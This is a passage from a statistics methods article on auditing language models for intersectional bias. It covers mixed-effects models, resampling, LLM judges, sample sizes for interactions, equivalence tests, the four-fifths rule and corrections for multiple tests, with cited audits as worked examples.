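In the example with the odd name, the five averages for minority women are 64, 64, 64, 64 and 49. Their mean has a standard error of 3 points, which is as large as the interaction itself, so the auditor no longer reports an interaction.

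In the largest audit to work this way, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) inserted the names of politicians, countries and companies into about 12,000 sentence templates. They collected 1.9 billion data points from 16 models, about 784 million of them on politicians. They averaged the results to one score per politician before testing, to avoid counting repeated measurements as independent ones, which they call pseudoreplication. Their comparison of women with men therefore rests on fewer than 1,000 people. Women averaged 0.075 and men −0.019, a significant difference.

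Averaging also changes what an effect size means. Elbouanani and colleagues report a Cohen's d (the gap divided by the standard deviation) of 0.989 for gender, which is large by their convention. Their scores are in units of the standard deviation across politicians of predictions for the same sentence, so the gap in a typical sentence is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Cohen's d is large because averaging over thousands of sentences removes most of the other variation.

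Even this audit would have little data for some interactions. It has 99 far-right men but only 14 far-right women, so any estimate of how the gender gap varies with political alignment would depend heavily on those 14.

The right unit also depends on the claim. Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that larger models are more biased, but for that comparison they again calculate the degrees of freedom from the number of entities. A claim about model size in general requires many models, and they had 16, several from the same family.

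### Mixed-effects models

Averaging the results for each name accounts for variation between names but not between templates. An auditor could instead calculate the interaction separately in each template and test whether the mean is zero, but this test would not detect the influence of an unusual name that appears in every template. A mixed-effects model accounts for variation between both names and templates.

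Such a model contains fixed effects, which are the quantities the auditor wants to estimate, and random effects, which are deviations that the model treats as draws from a wider population. Mobility Engineering's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* gives an example from defence testing, where a random effect for each day allows engineers to generalise beyond the few days they observed. For an audit of gender and minority status, the model is

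score = baseline + woman + minority + (woman × minority) + name + template + (template × woman) + (template × minority) + (template × woman × minority) + noise

The first four terms are fixed, and woman × minority is the interaction. The name and template terms are random intercepts, which allow some names and templates to score higher overall. They are called crossed random effects because each name appears with each template. The three terms that multiply a template by an attribute are random slopes, which allow the gaps, and the interaction itself, to differ between templates. Names have no such slopes because a name never changes cell. (Some models also give each cell a random effect, but for a different purpose: to stabilise estimates for small groups.)

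In a balanced design, the main contributions to the variance of the interaction estimate are

4 × (name variance ÷ names per cell) + (variance of the interaction between templates ÷ templates) + 4 × (remaining variance ÷ calls per cell)

In the running example, the name variance is 5 and the remaining variance is 95. Suppose the audit also uses 12 templates, and the interaction has a standard deviation of 4 points across them. Names then contribute 4 × 5/5 = 4 to the variance of the estimate, templates contribute 16/12 = 1.33, and the remaining variation contributes 4 × 95/5,000 = 0.08. The standard error is √5.41, or 2.3 points. Doubling the number of calls would reduce the total variance from 5.41 to 5.37.

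Many published analyses include random intercepts but not random slopes. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) tested an interaction between modality and search with only a random intercept for each prompt. The intercept accounts for some prompts being harder than others, but the analysis still assumes that the interaction is the same in every prompt. If the interaction varies between prompts, the standard error is too small.

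The choice of what counts as one observation can change a result considerably. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of articles in Nature-family journals. When the researchers averaged within each article before testing, the difference in correctness between the top-rated human reviewer and GPT-5.2 had a p-value of 0.046. When they instead fitted a mixed model to the individual review comments, with a random intercept for each article, the p-value was below 0.001. They attribute the change to the mixed model's greater power. But they included no random slope, which amounts to assuming that the gap between reviewers was the same in every article. The smaller p-value could therefore come from an understated standard error, and the two p-values alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

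Mixed models need enough units to estimate each variance. With three or four templates, the software often estimates a slope variance of zero, which amounts to leaving out the random slope. When the design is balanced and has only one source of variation to allow for, averaging is simpler and gives nearly the same answer.

The variances can also help an evaluator decide whether to repeat questions or write new ones. In NIST's analysis, a set of models scored about 83% on each of two tasks, reading small tables and identifying logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy task, the models answered repeated questions more consistently on the table task, but their accuracy varied more between questions. Repeating a question therefore adds less information on the table task, and an evaluator would do better to write new ones.

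### Resampling names and leaving them out

A cluster bootstrap avoids most of a mixed model's assumptions. The auditor draws five names at random from the five in each cell, allowing repeats, keeps all the calls for every name drawn, and recalculates the interaction. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. Resampling individual calls instead would understate the uncertainty, because every resample would contain much the same mix of names.

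With only five names, however, a cluster bootstrap gives too narrow an interval, because resampling them understates the variance between names by a fifth on average. Ordinary bootstraps have a similar problem. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and found that nearly all bootstrap intervals were overconfident. A cluster bootstrap is better suited to audits with dozens of names per cell.

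The auditor can also drop each name in turn and recalculate the interaction. In the example, removing the name that scores 49 moves the interaction from −3 to 0, while removing any of the other four moves it further from 0. If a result depends on one name, it is evidence about that name. This check is worth doing in every audit, but it cannot replace a name-level test, because several slightly unusual names can produce a false interaction that remains after any one of them is removed.

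### 9,450 prompts from 70 scenarios

The best-known dataset of this kind comes from Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2023 used a language model to help write 70 decision scenarios, such as whether to approve a loan or grant parole. They filled each scenario with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 70 × 9 × 3 × 5 = 9,450 prompts. They then measured the probability that Claude 2.0, now a very old model, would answer "yes", and analysed it in log-odds.

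The audit's mixed model had random effects that let both the baseline and each attribute's effect vary between scenarios, so it did not treat the 135 versions of one loan application as independent observations. The language model favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people over a 60-year-old white man, and disfavoured older people. A simpler calculation that averaged the differences within scenarios gave very similar estimates and error bars. In a version of the audit that signalled race and gender through names, the mixed model had no random effect for the name.

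The prompts crossed race with gender, but the statistical model had no race-by-gender term. Tamkin and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest adding interaction terms. It would be enough to average each scenario's results over the nine ages, calculate how much the gender gap among Black people differs from the gap among white people, and test whether the mean of the 70 differences is zero. Five races and three genders give eight such contrasts. Each would have 70 observations, one per scenario, rather than 9,450, one per prompt.

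Huijzer and Chen later adapted the 70 scenarios for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They used six backgrounds, two genders, three ages, two languages and six sets of instructions, each with one explicit description and four names, for a total of 151,200 decision prompts. Their analysis was worse than the original in one respect, because it had a random intercept for each scenario but no random slopes. Yet the effects in their results varied between scenarios, with an average gap between backgrounds of 5.3 percentage points in finance scenarios and 3.1 overall. They also estimated only main effects and did not correct for the number of tests. The same four names represented each combination of background and gender throughout, so adding an interaction term would not have been enough to separate the effects of gender and background from those of the names.

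The study's largest gap also has the least data behind it. With identities stated explicitly in Dutch, GPT-4o was 19.5 percentage points more likely to answer "Yes" for African-Americans than for European-Americans. That figure is based on only 10 of the 70 scenarios, because it excludes those in which the average probability of a "Yes" was below 5% or above 95%.

### When a language model does the scoring

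All of this assumes the scores are correct. Auditors who study free text often use another language model, called a judge, to score it. *ABLEIST* (2025), an intersectional audit of disability bias in hiring scenarios, compared several models as judges. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 had macro F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.93. Macro F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect judge scores 1.

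A judge whose error rates are the same in every cell does not create an interaction on the probability scale, but it does shrink a real one. If it catches 90% of biased replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others, a true interaction of 6 percentage points will be measured as 5.1. Biases that add across attributes also cancel out of the interaction estimate, as when a judge takes 1 point from letters about non-minority women, 2 from letters about minority men and 3 from letters about minority women. An error specific to one combination of attributes can create a false interaction. For example, if a judge rewards length and the model writes unusually short letters for minority women, the scores will show an interaction even if the letters are equally good, and adding more replies or names will not remove it.

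A judge that agrees closely with human raters can still produce false positives. Arawjo simulated judges with various biases and compared groups that did not truly differ. On rating scales such as 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement between judge and humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range usually called "almost perfect". This is likely because a noisy judge's errors widen the spread of scores and hide its bias, while a precise judge's small, consistent bias produces a clear difference. For yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduced the risk, but one simulated judge with an agreement of 0.81 still produced false positives about 37% of the time.

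The same thing happened with real essays. Arawjo took 860 essays on four topics by students learning English and averaged the scores of six judges from different providers. On a sample of 30 essays per topic, agreement with trained raters was 0.66, conventionally called "substantial". The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The judges overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points and underrated those about distance learning by 0.06.

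Arawjo's software package, evalstats, corrects for this with a method called prediction-powered inference. People score a random sample of replies from each group. The average difference between their scores and the judge's on that sample is an estimate of the judge's bias. The software uses this estimate to adjust the judge's average for the whole group, and adds the estimate's uncertainty to the standard error. With the correction, the difference between topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Across 300 random choices of essays to label, the corrected test found a difference in 5% of cases, the rate expected by chance.

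The correction shows how little the judge's scores are worth on their own. If n is the number of human labels in a group, N the number of replies the judge scored and ρ the correlation between judge and humans, then

effective sample size = n ÷ [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)]

With 30 human labels, 5,000 judged replies and a ρ² of 0.4, the effective sample size is about 50. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per group and a ρ² of at least 0.4, and advises against using a judge if ρ² is below 0.2.

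An audit of interactions needs these labels in every cell. The main function of evalstats can currently correct for judge error with only one factor, and it can't combine the correction with repeated runs. To get around the one-factor limit, an auditor could enter the four combinations of gender and minority status as one factor and calculate the interaction from the corrected means. The labelled replies should also cover many names, because 30 labels for a single name would show only how the judge scores replies about that name.

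## How much data an interaction needs and what a null result shows

After correcting for repeated names and templates, an auditor knows how many independent observations an audit contains. The number required depends on the size of the effect, and detecting an interaction usually requires far more data than detecting a main effect.

### The factors of 4 and 16

Suppose an auditor splits N independent replies equally over the four cells of a two-by-two design, and scores within each cell have standard deviation σ. The gender gap compares two halves of the data, so each mean comes from N/2 replies. The standard error of the gap is

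√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction adds and subtracts four means, each from N/4 replies, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

This is twice as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so an interaction as large as the main effect needs 4 times the data. If the interaction is only half as large, it needs another factor of 4, or 16 times the data in total. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, made this rule well known. He considers half the size of the main effect a reasonable starting guess, and the required multiple changes quickly with that guess. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), his follow-up under the same title, works through three cases with an average effect of 20:

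| Effect in group A | Effect in group B | Interaction | Data needed, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | the same |

Auditors usually plan for 80% power. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, an estimate is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to pass that point, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 standard errors from zero. A design's minimum detectable effect is therefore 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate.

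In the applicant example, σ is 10 and the average gender effect is −3.5 points. Setting 2.8 × 20/√N equal to 3.5 gives an N of 256. For the interaction of −3 points, setting 2.8 × 40/√N equal to 3 gives an N of 1,394. The minority effect of −5.5 points requires an N of 104.

Testing many interactions increases the number of replies needed, but much less than in proportion to the number of tests. If an auditor tests the 738 pairs of identity values in the simulation by Rahul and colleagues, a strict correction divides the significance cut-off by 738. An estimate must then exceed 3.98 standard errors instead of 1.96, and 80% power for the interaction of −3 takes about 4,100 replies, three times as many as for a single test.

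### Coding, unequal cells and paired prompts

A regression can report different numbers for the same data, depending on how the analyst codes the attributes. These are the expected results for 400 replies in the applicant example:

| Values for man and woman, majority and minority | Gender coefficient (standard error) | Interaction coefficient (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and +0.5 | −3.5 (1.0) | −3 (2.0) |
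| 0 and 1 | −2 (1.4) | −3 (2.0) |
| −1 and +1 (effect coding) | −1.75 (0.5) | −0.75 (0.5) |

The interaction is 1.5 standard errors from zero in every row, so the coding does not affect its p-value, but it does change what the gender coefficient means. With 0/1 coding, a common default, the coefficient is the gap among majority applicants only, estimated from half the data. An auditor who reports it as "the effect of gender" understates the average gap of 3.5 points.

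If the cells have different sizes, the variance of the interaction is σ² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + 1/n₄), and the smallest cells contribute the most to it. With 180 replies in each majority cell and 20 in each minority cell, the standard error is 3.3 points, compared with 2 points if the same 400 replies were split evenly. An even split would need only 144 replies to reach 3.3 points. Collecting more replies about majority applicants would barely reduce the standard error.

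For a yes-or-no outcome, σ² in each cell is p(1 − p), where p is that cell's rate. The hypothetical medical model with error rates of 2%, 8%, 8% and 20% has an interaction of 6 percentage points. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 710 independent answers per cell, or 2,850 in all.

Pairing prompts reduces the number of replies needed, because a résumé's quality cancels out of the contrast when the same résumé appears in all four cells. If scores for the same résumé have a correlation of ρ between cells, and the interaction does not vary between résumés, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 1,394 replies to 697, but it would also halve the number needed for the gender effect, so the ratio between the two would stay the same. *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, simulated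 this with 40 measurements per experiment. Pairing at a correlation of 0.5 raised power from about 35% to about 60%. When only one factor was paired, the interaction gained as much as that factor's main effect did. An auditor who can write male and female versions of each text, but needs different texts for each religion, would therefore still gain power to detect the interaction.

### Are interactions really harder to detect?

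The same tutorial argues that interactions are not inherently hard to detect. In a balanced two-by-two design, the interaction and both main effects are each calculated by adding two cell means and subtracting the other two. With effect coding, all three coefficients have the same standard error, so tests of equal-sized coefficients have equal power.

Jones (2025), in *Do factorial designs really provide equal power for interactions as main effects?*, simulated a case in which the main effects and the interaction have equal coefficients. He set three cells to 0.5 and the fourth to 2.5, so that neither treatment had an effect alone, and ran 10,001 simulated experiments with nine observations per cell. Power was 83% for each main effect and 82% for the interaction. Jones calls the case contrived and unlikely in practice, and expects most interactions to be much smaller than main effects.

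Both sides accept the algebra but disagree about which effects are likely. Under effect coding, equal coefficients mean that the interaction is twice the size of the main effect in points, which is the case in the last row of Gelman's table. Baranger (2019) says in *Interaction analyses* that an interaction half as large as the main effect needs 4 times the data, and one a quarter as large needs 16 times. These figures are consistent with Gelman's because Baranger measures effects as correlations, and an interaction half the size of the main effect in points is a quarter of its size as a correlation.

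Jones's contrived case is more plausible in audits than he suggests. A model that penalises only minority women and treats the other three groups alike fits his pattern, and this is the kind of discrimination specific to Black women that Crenshaw described. Tests for the interaction and the average gap also have equal power if either attribute alone triggers the full penalty and having both adds nothing, as when majority men score 70 and everyone else scores 64. The interaction can even be easier to detect than the average gap when the gap reverses direction between groups. In the GPT-3.5 résumé scores from An and colleagues, for example, the interaction is six times the average race gap and, with equal cell sizes, would need about a tenth of the data to detect.

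The sample size needed to detect an interaction depends on its pattern, which an auditor rarely knows beforehand. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes 12 types by shape, including effects that reverse, disappear or only weaken in the second group. Detecting a weakened effect takes a large sample. In an example from Data Colada, a blog on research methods, a two-cell study has 100 people, and the four-cell follow-up testing whether some condition reduces the effect by 70% needs 800. The same arithmetic applies when an auditor finds a gender gap and then tests whether it is smaller for one religion. Without a specific hypothesis, planning for an interaction half the size of the main effect is safer than planning for an equal one.

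### Simulating the audit before running it

The formulas assume independent replies and a simple test. An auditor whose design has names, templates, ratings from 1 to 5 and a correction for many tests can simulate it instead:

1. Choose the four cell means, including the smallest interaction worth finding.
2. Generate artificial scores with realistic variation between names, templates and repeated calls, then round them to the rating scale.
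3. Run the complete planned analysis, including any correction, and record whether it finds the interaction.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The share of runs that find the interaction is the power.
5. Set the interaction to zero and repeat. The share of runs that find one is now the false positive rate.
6. Change the numbers of names, templates and calls until the power is high enough.

The Cambridge tutorial used 2,000 simulated experiments per design, which gives an estimated power of 80% a standard error of just under 1 percentage point. The runs simulated with no interaction are as important as the others, because an analysis that treats repeated calls as independent will seem to have high power while producing mostly false positives.

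In the earlier design with five names per cell, 12 templates and 20,000 calls, the interaction's standard error was 2.3 points, which gives only about 25% power to detect an interaction of −3 points. Reaching 80% power requires a standard error of 1.07, or a variance of 1.15. Variation between the 12 templates alone contributes 1.33 to the variance, so adding names or calls cannot raise power to 80%. With 40 templates and 30 names per cell, the same 20,000 calls would give about 80% power.

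### Why weak designs exaggerate what they find

An underpowered audit misses most real interactions, and it overstates those it does find. In the applicant example with 400 replies, an estimated interaction must exceed 3.92 points to be significant, but the true value is 3. Every significant estimate is therefore too large by at least 30%, and on average by much more:

| Independent replies | Standard error | Power | Minimum detectable effect | Average size of significant estimates |
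|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 12% | 11.2 | 9.8 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 32% | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 1,394 | 1.07 | 80% | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 4,140 | 0.62 | over 99% | 1.7 | 3.0 |

In Gelman's example, a study designed to detect a main effect with 80% power has 10% power to detect an interaction half as large. Statistically significant estimates of the interaction are on average more than three times the true value, and about 4% of them have the wrong sign.

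Exaggerated estimates also make follow-up studies too small. An auditor who found −5.2 with 400 replies and used that figure to plan a confirmation would calculate that 464 replies give 80% power. Because the true interaction is −3, 464 replies give only 37% power. The confirmation would probably fail, and readers might mistake the original finding for a false positive.

Auditors with weak designs are also tempted to compare p-values between groups. With 400 replies and estimates at their true values, the gender gap is 5 points among minority applicants (p = 0.0004) and 2 points among majority applicants (p = 0.16). These two p-values don't show that the model discriminates by gender only among minority applicants, because the interaction test, which tests the difference between the gaps, gives p = 0.13. Data Colada lists comparing p-values in this way among the likely reasons so many small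 studies have reported successful interactions.

### Two null hypotheses about fairness

A p-value of 0.13 does not settle what the auditor should tell the public. Himmelreich and colleagues show that whether a model is judged adequate for a small group can depend on who carries the burden of proof. They require the model to reach a performance level c, such as 70% accuracy, in every group. Let m be the observed accuracy in a group with n cases.

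The optimist's null hypothesis is that the model reaches c in every group. The optimist calls it unfair only if, for some group,

m + 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n) < c

The pessimist's null hypothesis is that at least one group falls short. The pessimist calls the model fair only if, for every group,

m − 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n) > c

The square root is the standard error of the accuracy, and 1.64 gives a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. For one group and a required accuracy of 70%, the rules work out as follows:

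| Verdict | Correct answers out of 20 | Correct answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair under both | 10 or fewer | 675 or fewer |
| Fair to the optimist, unproven to the pessimist | 11 to 16 | 676 to 723 |
| Fair under both | 17 or more | 724 or more |

With 20 cases in a cell, the verdict depends on the choice of null hypothesis when measured accuracy is anywhere from 55% to 80%. Both choices have serious drawbacks in cells this small. If the null hypothesis is that the model meets the required accuracy, the test will miss a cell with a true accuracy of 60% in about three audits out of four. If the null hypothesis is that the model falls short, a model with a true accuracy of 80% in each of eight cells would pass all eight tests in fewer than 1 audit in 1,000.

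The formula is also unreliable for small cells. If the true accuracy were 70%, 17 or more correct answers out of 20 would occur 11% of the time, not the 5% the formula implies. A group with a single case, answered correctly, has a standard error of zero, so its pessimistic lower bound would be 100% accuracy. Exact binomial limits avoid this with no extra effort.

Himmelreich and colleagues worry that the optimist's rule gives developers a reason not to collect data, since a sparse cell hardly ever contains enough data to prove unfairness. They tested this on 18 fairness datasets by training models on growing shares of the data, and the optimist's score generally rose. This suggests that developers who train on the data they collect have some reason to collect more. But an auditor does not retrain a finished language model, so collecting more replies only narrows the interval. The optimist's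 upper limit then tends to fall toward the true accuracy, which leaves an incentive to stop early.

### Showing that an interaction is small

These rules only set a minimum for each group, but the pessimist's reasoning also applies to testing interactions. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the interaction is at least as large as some margin in either direction. The auditor sets the margin before seeing the data, and rejecting the null shows that the interaction is smaller than the margin. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. At the 0.05 level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

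In the applicant example, the estimate of −3 from 400 replies has a 90% interval from −6.3 to +0.3. With a margin of 3 points, the result is inconclusive because the audit has neither detected an interaction nor ruled out one that large. Even an estimate of zero would not have ruled one out, because its interval would run from −3.3 to +3.3. If the true interaction were zero, the auditor would need about 1,520 replies for an 80% chance of showing that it is smaller than 3 points. A very large audit can also show that an interaction is not zero but is too small to matter.

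*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) makes the same argument about probes, which are simple classifiers that look for demographic information in a model's internal activity. In its introductory example, a gender probe is perfect on paired sentences such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but performs at about chance on a hundred realistic sentences, few of which mention gender. Hai and Li derive the smallest share of gendered sentences that a sample can detect, and say that if the share is below this minimum, a null result should be reported as "underpowered", not "unbiased".

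### Thresholds that ignore uncertainty

Employment regulators have often used a simpler test, the four-fifths (80%) rule. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's. *Title VII and AI* (2023), from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, discussed how to assess adverse impact when an employer uses AI to select candidates.

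The ratio alone does not account for sample size. If two groups of 20 applicants each have a true acceptance rate of 50%, one group's observed rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's in 46% of audits. With 1,000 applicants per group, observed rates of 50% and 42% pass the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.84, although a gap that large would almost never occur if the true rates were equal. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* calculated both kinds of error for a range of pass rates and concluded that the rule misses many real cases of discrimination and wrongly flags a substantial share of fair practices.

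Crossing attributes makes the false alarms worse, because the rule compares each group with the one that has the highest rate. With eight cells of 20 applicants, all with a true rate of 50%, the lowest observed rate will typically be around 34% and the highest around 66% by chance alone, a ratio of about 0.5. Each cell would need about 160 applicants for the typical ratio of lowest to highest to reach 0.8.

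An auditor who quotes only the regulation's 80% figure leaves out its exceptions. Under these, a larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a smaller one may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

The rule may soon disappear from federal guidance. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the commission planned to rescind the guidelines containing it, with final action projected for November 2026. After the Justice Department called the guidelines unlawful in an opinion, OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to them from its own regulations. Employers would still be liable for disparate impact, because the statute imposes that liability.

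New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. For each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, the auditor reports an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The law sets no pass mark and does not require a confidence interval or a significance test. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The audits are intersectional in the everyday sense because they cover combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, but an impact ratio, like the largest-gap metrics, cannot measure an interaction. Anyone with the selection rate and number of applicants for each combination can calculate the interaction and its standard error.

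### An audit with 36 null results

Vohra and Ravikiran ran a careful audit that reported a null result. Martin Lukk's FairFund-Bench (2026), an earlier benchmark of charitable aid, had found that question format could reverse a model's bias. Models rated appeals from Black claimants 0.090 points higher than those from white claimants on a five-point scale, but placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions lower when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

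The study's main analysis had 36 contrasts, one for each combination of three domains, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female). None was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The primary test, fixed before data collection, was for an interaction between format and group in hiring. It tested whether Black applicants did better under rating than under ranking. The estimate was +0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +0.17.

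That interval is too wide to settle the question. Hiring ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the published interaction of 0.090 points is roughly 0.07 standard deviations, well inside the interval. If the true interaction were that size, the test would have had about 13% power. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that this test is not enough to support the argument on its own.

Results reported as "none survived correction" can also differ greatly in strength. In lending, Black applicants received ratings 0.045 points higher than white applicants, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074. The p-value is about 0.002, but when only one of 36 tests has a small p-value, it must be below about 0.0014 to survive correction. The estimate in hiring was similar, at +0.047. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that readers could interpret these figures as a small, consistent advantage for Black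 applicants when applicants are rated.

Disparities of known size were added to the triage rankings to test what the audit could detect. An added disparity of 0.50 was estimated at 0.48 and one of 0.25 at 0.19, both clearly different from zero. Disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 were estimated at 0.08 and 0.03, with intervals that included zero. The method therefore detects large effects, but the disputed effects are small.

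The equivalence tests are better evidence. Vohra and Ravikiran took the published effects as margins:

| Domain | Rating advantage of 0.090 points | Ranking penalty of 0.067 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Ruled out (at most 0.084) | Ruled out after extra data (at most 0.052) |
| Lending | Ruled out | Not settled |
| Triage | Ruled out | Not settled |

The first hiring rankings could only exclude penalties above 0.174 positions, so the researchers collected 12,000 more ranking slots. They disclose that they decided this after seeing the first estimate, and they report the extension separately. For lending and triage, the minimum detectable effects in the ranking format were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, both above the margin.

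The result for hiring ratings is fragile because a standard error about 15% larger would push the bound past 0.090. The main model had random intercepts for profiles and names but no random slopes. Vohra and Ravikiran report that adding random slopes left the estimate unchanged, but they do not report the width of the interval, which is what random slopes mainly affect in a balanced design. They also note that their bounds leave out variation between repeated runs.

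In the audit, the models ranked all four applications equal every time the applications differed only in names signalling different races, or only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The instructions allowed ties, so this design gives no estimate of bias at any sample size. All the ranking results above come from applications that also differed in quality.

The audit does not estimate a race-by-gender interaction. Its names vary by both race and gender, but each published contrast averages over one of the two, which would hide race gaps in opposite directions for women and men. The interactions it reports are between group and question format.

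The data could support a test of whether the Black–white gap in hiring ratings differs between women and men, but the test would not be very sensitive. The gap has a standard error of 0.023 points, so the difference in the gap between women and men would have a standard error of about 0.046. The minimum detectable interaction would be about 0.13 points, which is larger than the main effect the audit was meant to find.

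## Controlling false positives across many tests

If no attributes interact, an auditor who tests 375 pairwise cells at the 0.05 cut-off will get about 19 false positives on average. The auditor needs a stricter cut-off, and how strict depends on which errors matter most.

### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. For m independent tests at cut-off α, it equals 1 − (1 − α)^m when there are no real effects. At α = 0.05, that is 23% for 5 tests, 51% for 14 and almost 100% for 375. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged results that are false positives, with the share counted as zero if an audit flags nothing.

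The false discovery rate is suitable for screening, where the auditor retests every flagged cell on new data. If the rate is 5% and the auditor flags 40 cells, about 2 will typically be false, and the second test should remove most of them. The family-wise error rate is more suitable when a report accuses a company of discrimination, because wrongly saying that its model discriminates against Muslim women harms the company even if the other 39 findings are right.

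The false discovery rate is an average over many audits, so controlling it does not guarantee anything about a single one. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, describes 5% control as a guarantee that about 5% of flagged results are expected to be false. When tests are correlated, false positives tend to occur together, so most audits may have none and a few may have many. If there are no real interactions, every flag is false, and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive.

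### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Suppose an audit produces five p-values. Three common corrections compare them with different cut-offs:

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Results flagged | 2 | 3 | 4 |

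With five tests, Bonferroni divides 0.05 by 5 and uses 0.01 as the cut-off for every test. Holm goes through the p-values from smallest to largest and sets each cut-off by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests remaining, which is 5, then 4, then 3. Here, Holm stops at 0.03, the first p-value above its cut-off.

Both methods keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. To see why Holm does, suppose k of the null hypotheses are true. When Holm reaches the first of these, at least k tests remain, so the cut-off is at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of the k true null hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most 5%. Holm never flags fewer results than Bonferroni and needs no extra assumption. With 375 cells the gain is small, because ten rejections raise the cut-off only from 0.000133 to 0.000137.

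Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, here at 0.05. Each p-value's cut-off is 0.05 times its rank, counting from the smallest, divided by the number of tests. The method flags the largest p-value at or below its cut-off and every p-value ranked before it. If five tests each gave a p-value of 0.04, it would flag all five because the cut-off for the fifth is 0.05, while Holm would flag none.

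Software often reports adjusted p-values instead, which the auditor compares directly with 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg adjusted value is the p-value times the number of tests, divided by the p-value's rank. If the same calculation gives a lower result for any larger p-value, the lowest such result becomes the adjusted value. The five adjusted values here are 0.005, 0.02, 0.02, 0.0375 and 0.20.

### What overlapping cells do to the corrections

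Cells in the same table share data, so their tests are not independent. In a balanced two-by-two table, the four tests are equivalent. In the applicant example, all four cells differ from the prediction based on averages by 0.75 points, so all four tests give the same p-value. Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under any dependence, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances. But they are too strict here, because they divide 0.05 by 4 when there is effectively only one test.

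Cell estimates are less correlated in larger tables. In a balanced five-by-five table, the correlation is −0.25 between estimates for two cells in the same row and 0.06 between estimates for cells in different rows and columns, so Bonferroni loses little power. Benjamini–Hochberg is proven to work for independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence, but not for every correlation pattern of this sort. A version that holds under any dependence divides the cut-offs for m tests by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 6.5 for 375 tests.

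A different problem is that a real interaction in one cell distorts the measured interactions in the rest of its table. Suppose one cell of a five-by-five table scores 10 points below the additive baseline and the other 24 match it exactly. Compared with what the row and column averages predict, that cell is 6.4 points low, the other eight cells in its row and column are 1.6 points high, and the remaining 16 are 0.4 points low. With enough data, all 25 differences would be statistically significant. Rahul and colleagues checked for this by adding a term for the strongest cell to their additive model and retesting the rest. The cell for queer men had been significant in 12 language models, but it stayed significant in only 4 of them after the additive model included a term for transgender people described as queer. Auditors should therefore not count significant cells in the same table as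 separate findings.

### What a permutation test has to preserve

These corrections need a valid p-value for each cell. A permutation test can give one without assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. The auditor repeatedly rearranges the data in a way that would not change the test statistic's distribution if the null hypothesis were true, and recalculates the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of these statistics that are at least as large as the one from the original data.

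Shuffling the identity labels among the replies tests whether identity matters at all, because it removes main effects as well as interactions. A model without interactions may still penalise women and minorities separately. Rahul and colleagues find that the permutation tests, t-tests and rank tests that published audits use to support intersectional claims share the same null hypothesis, that identity has no effect.

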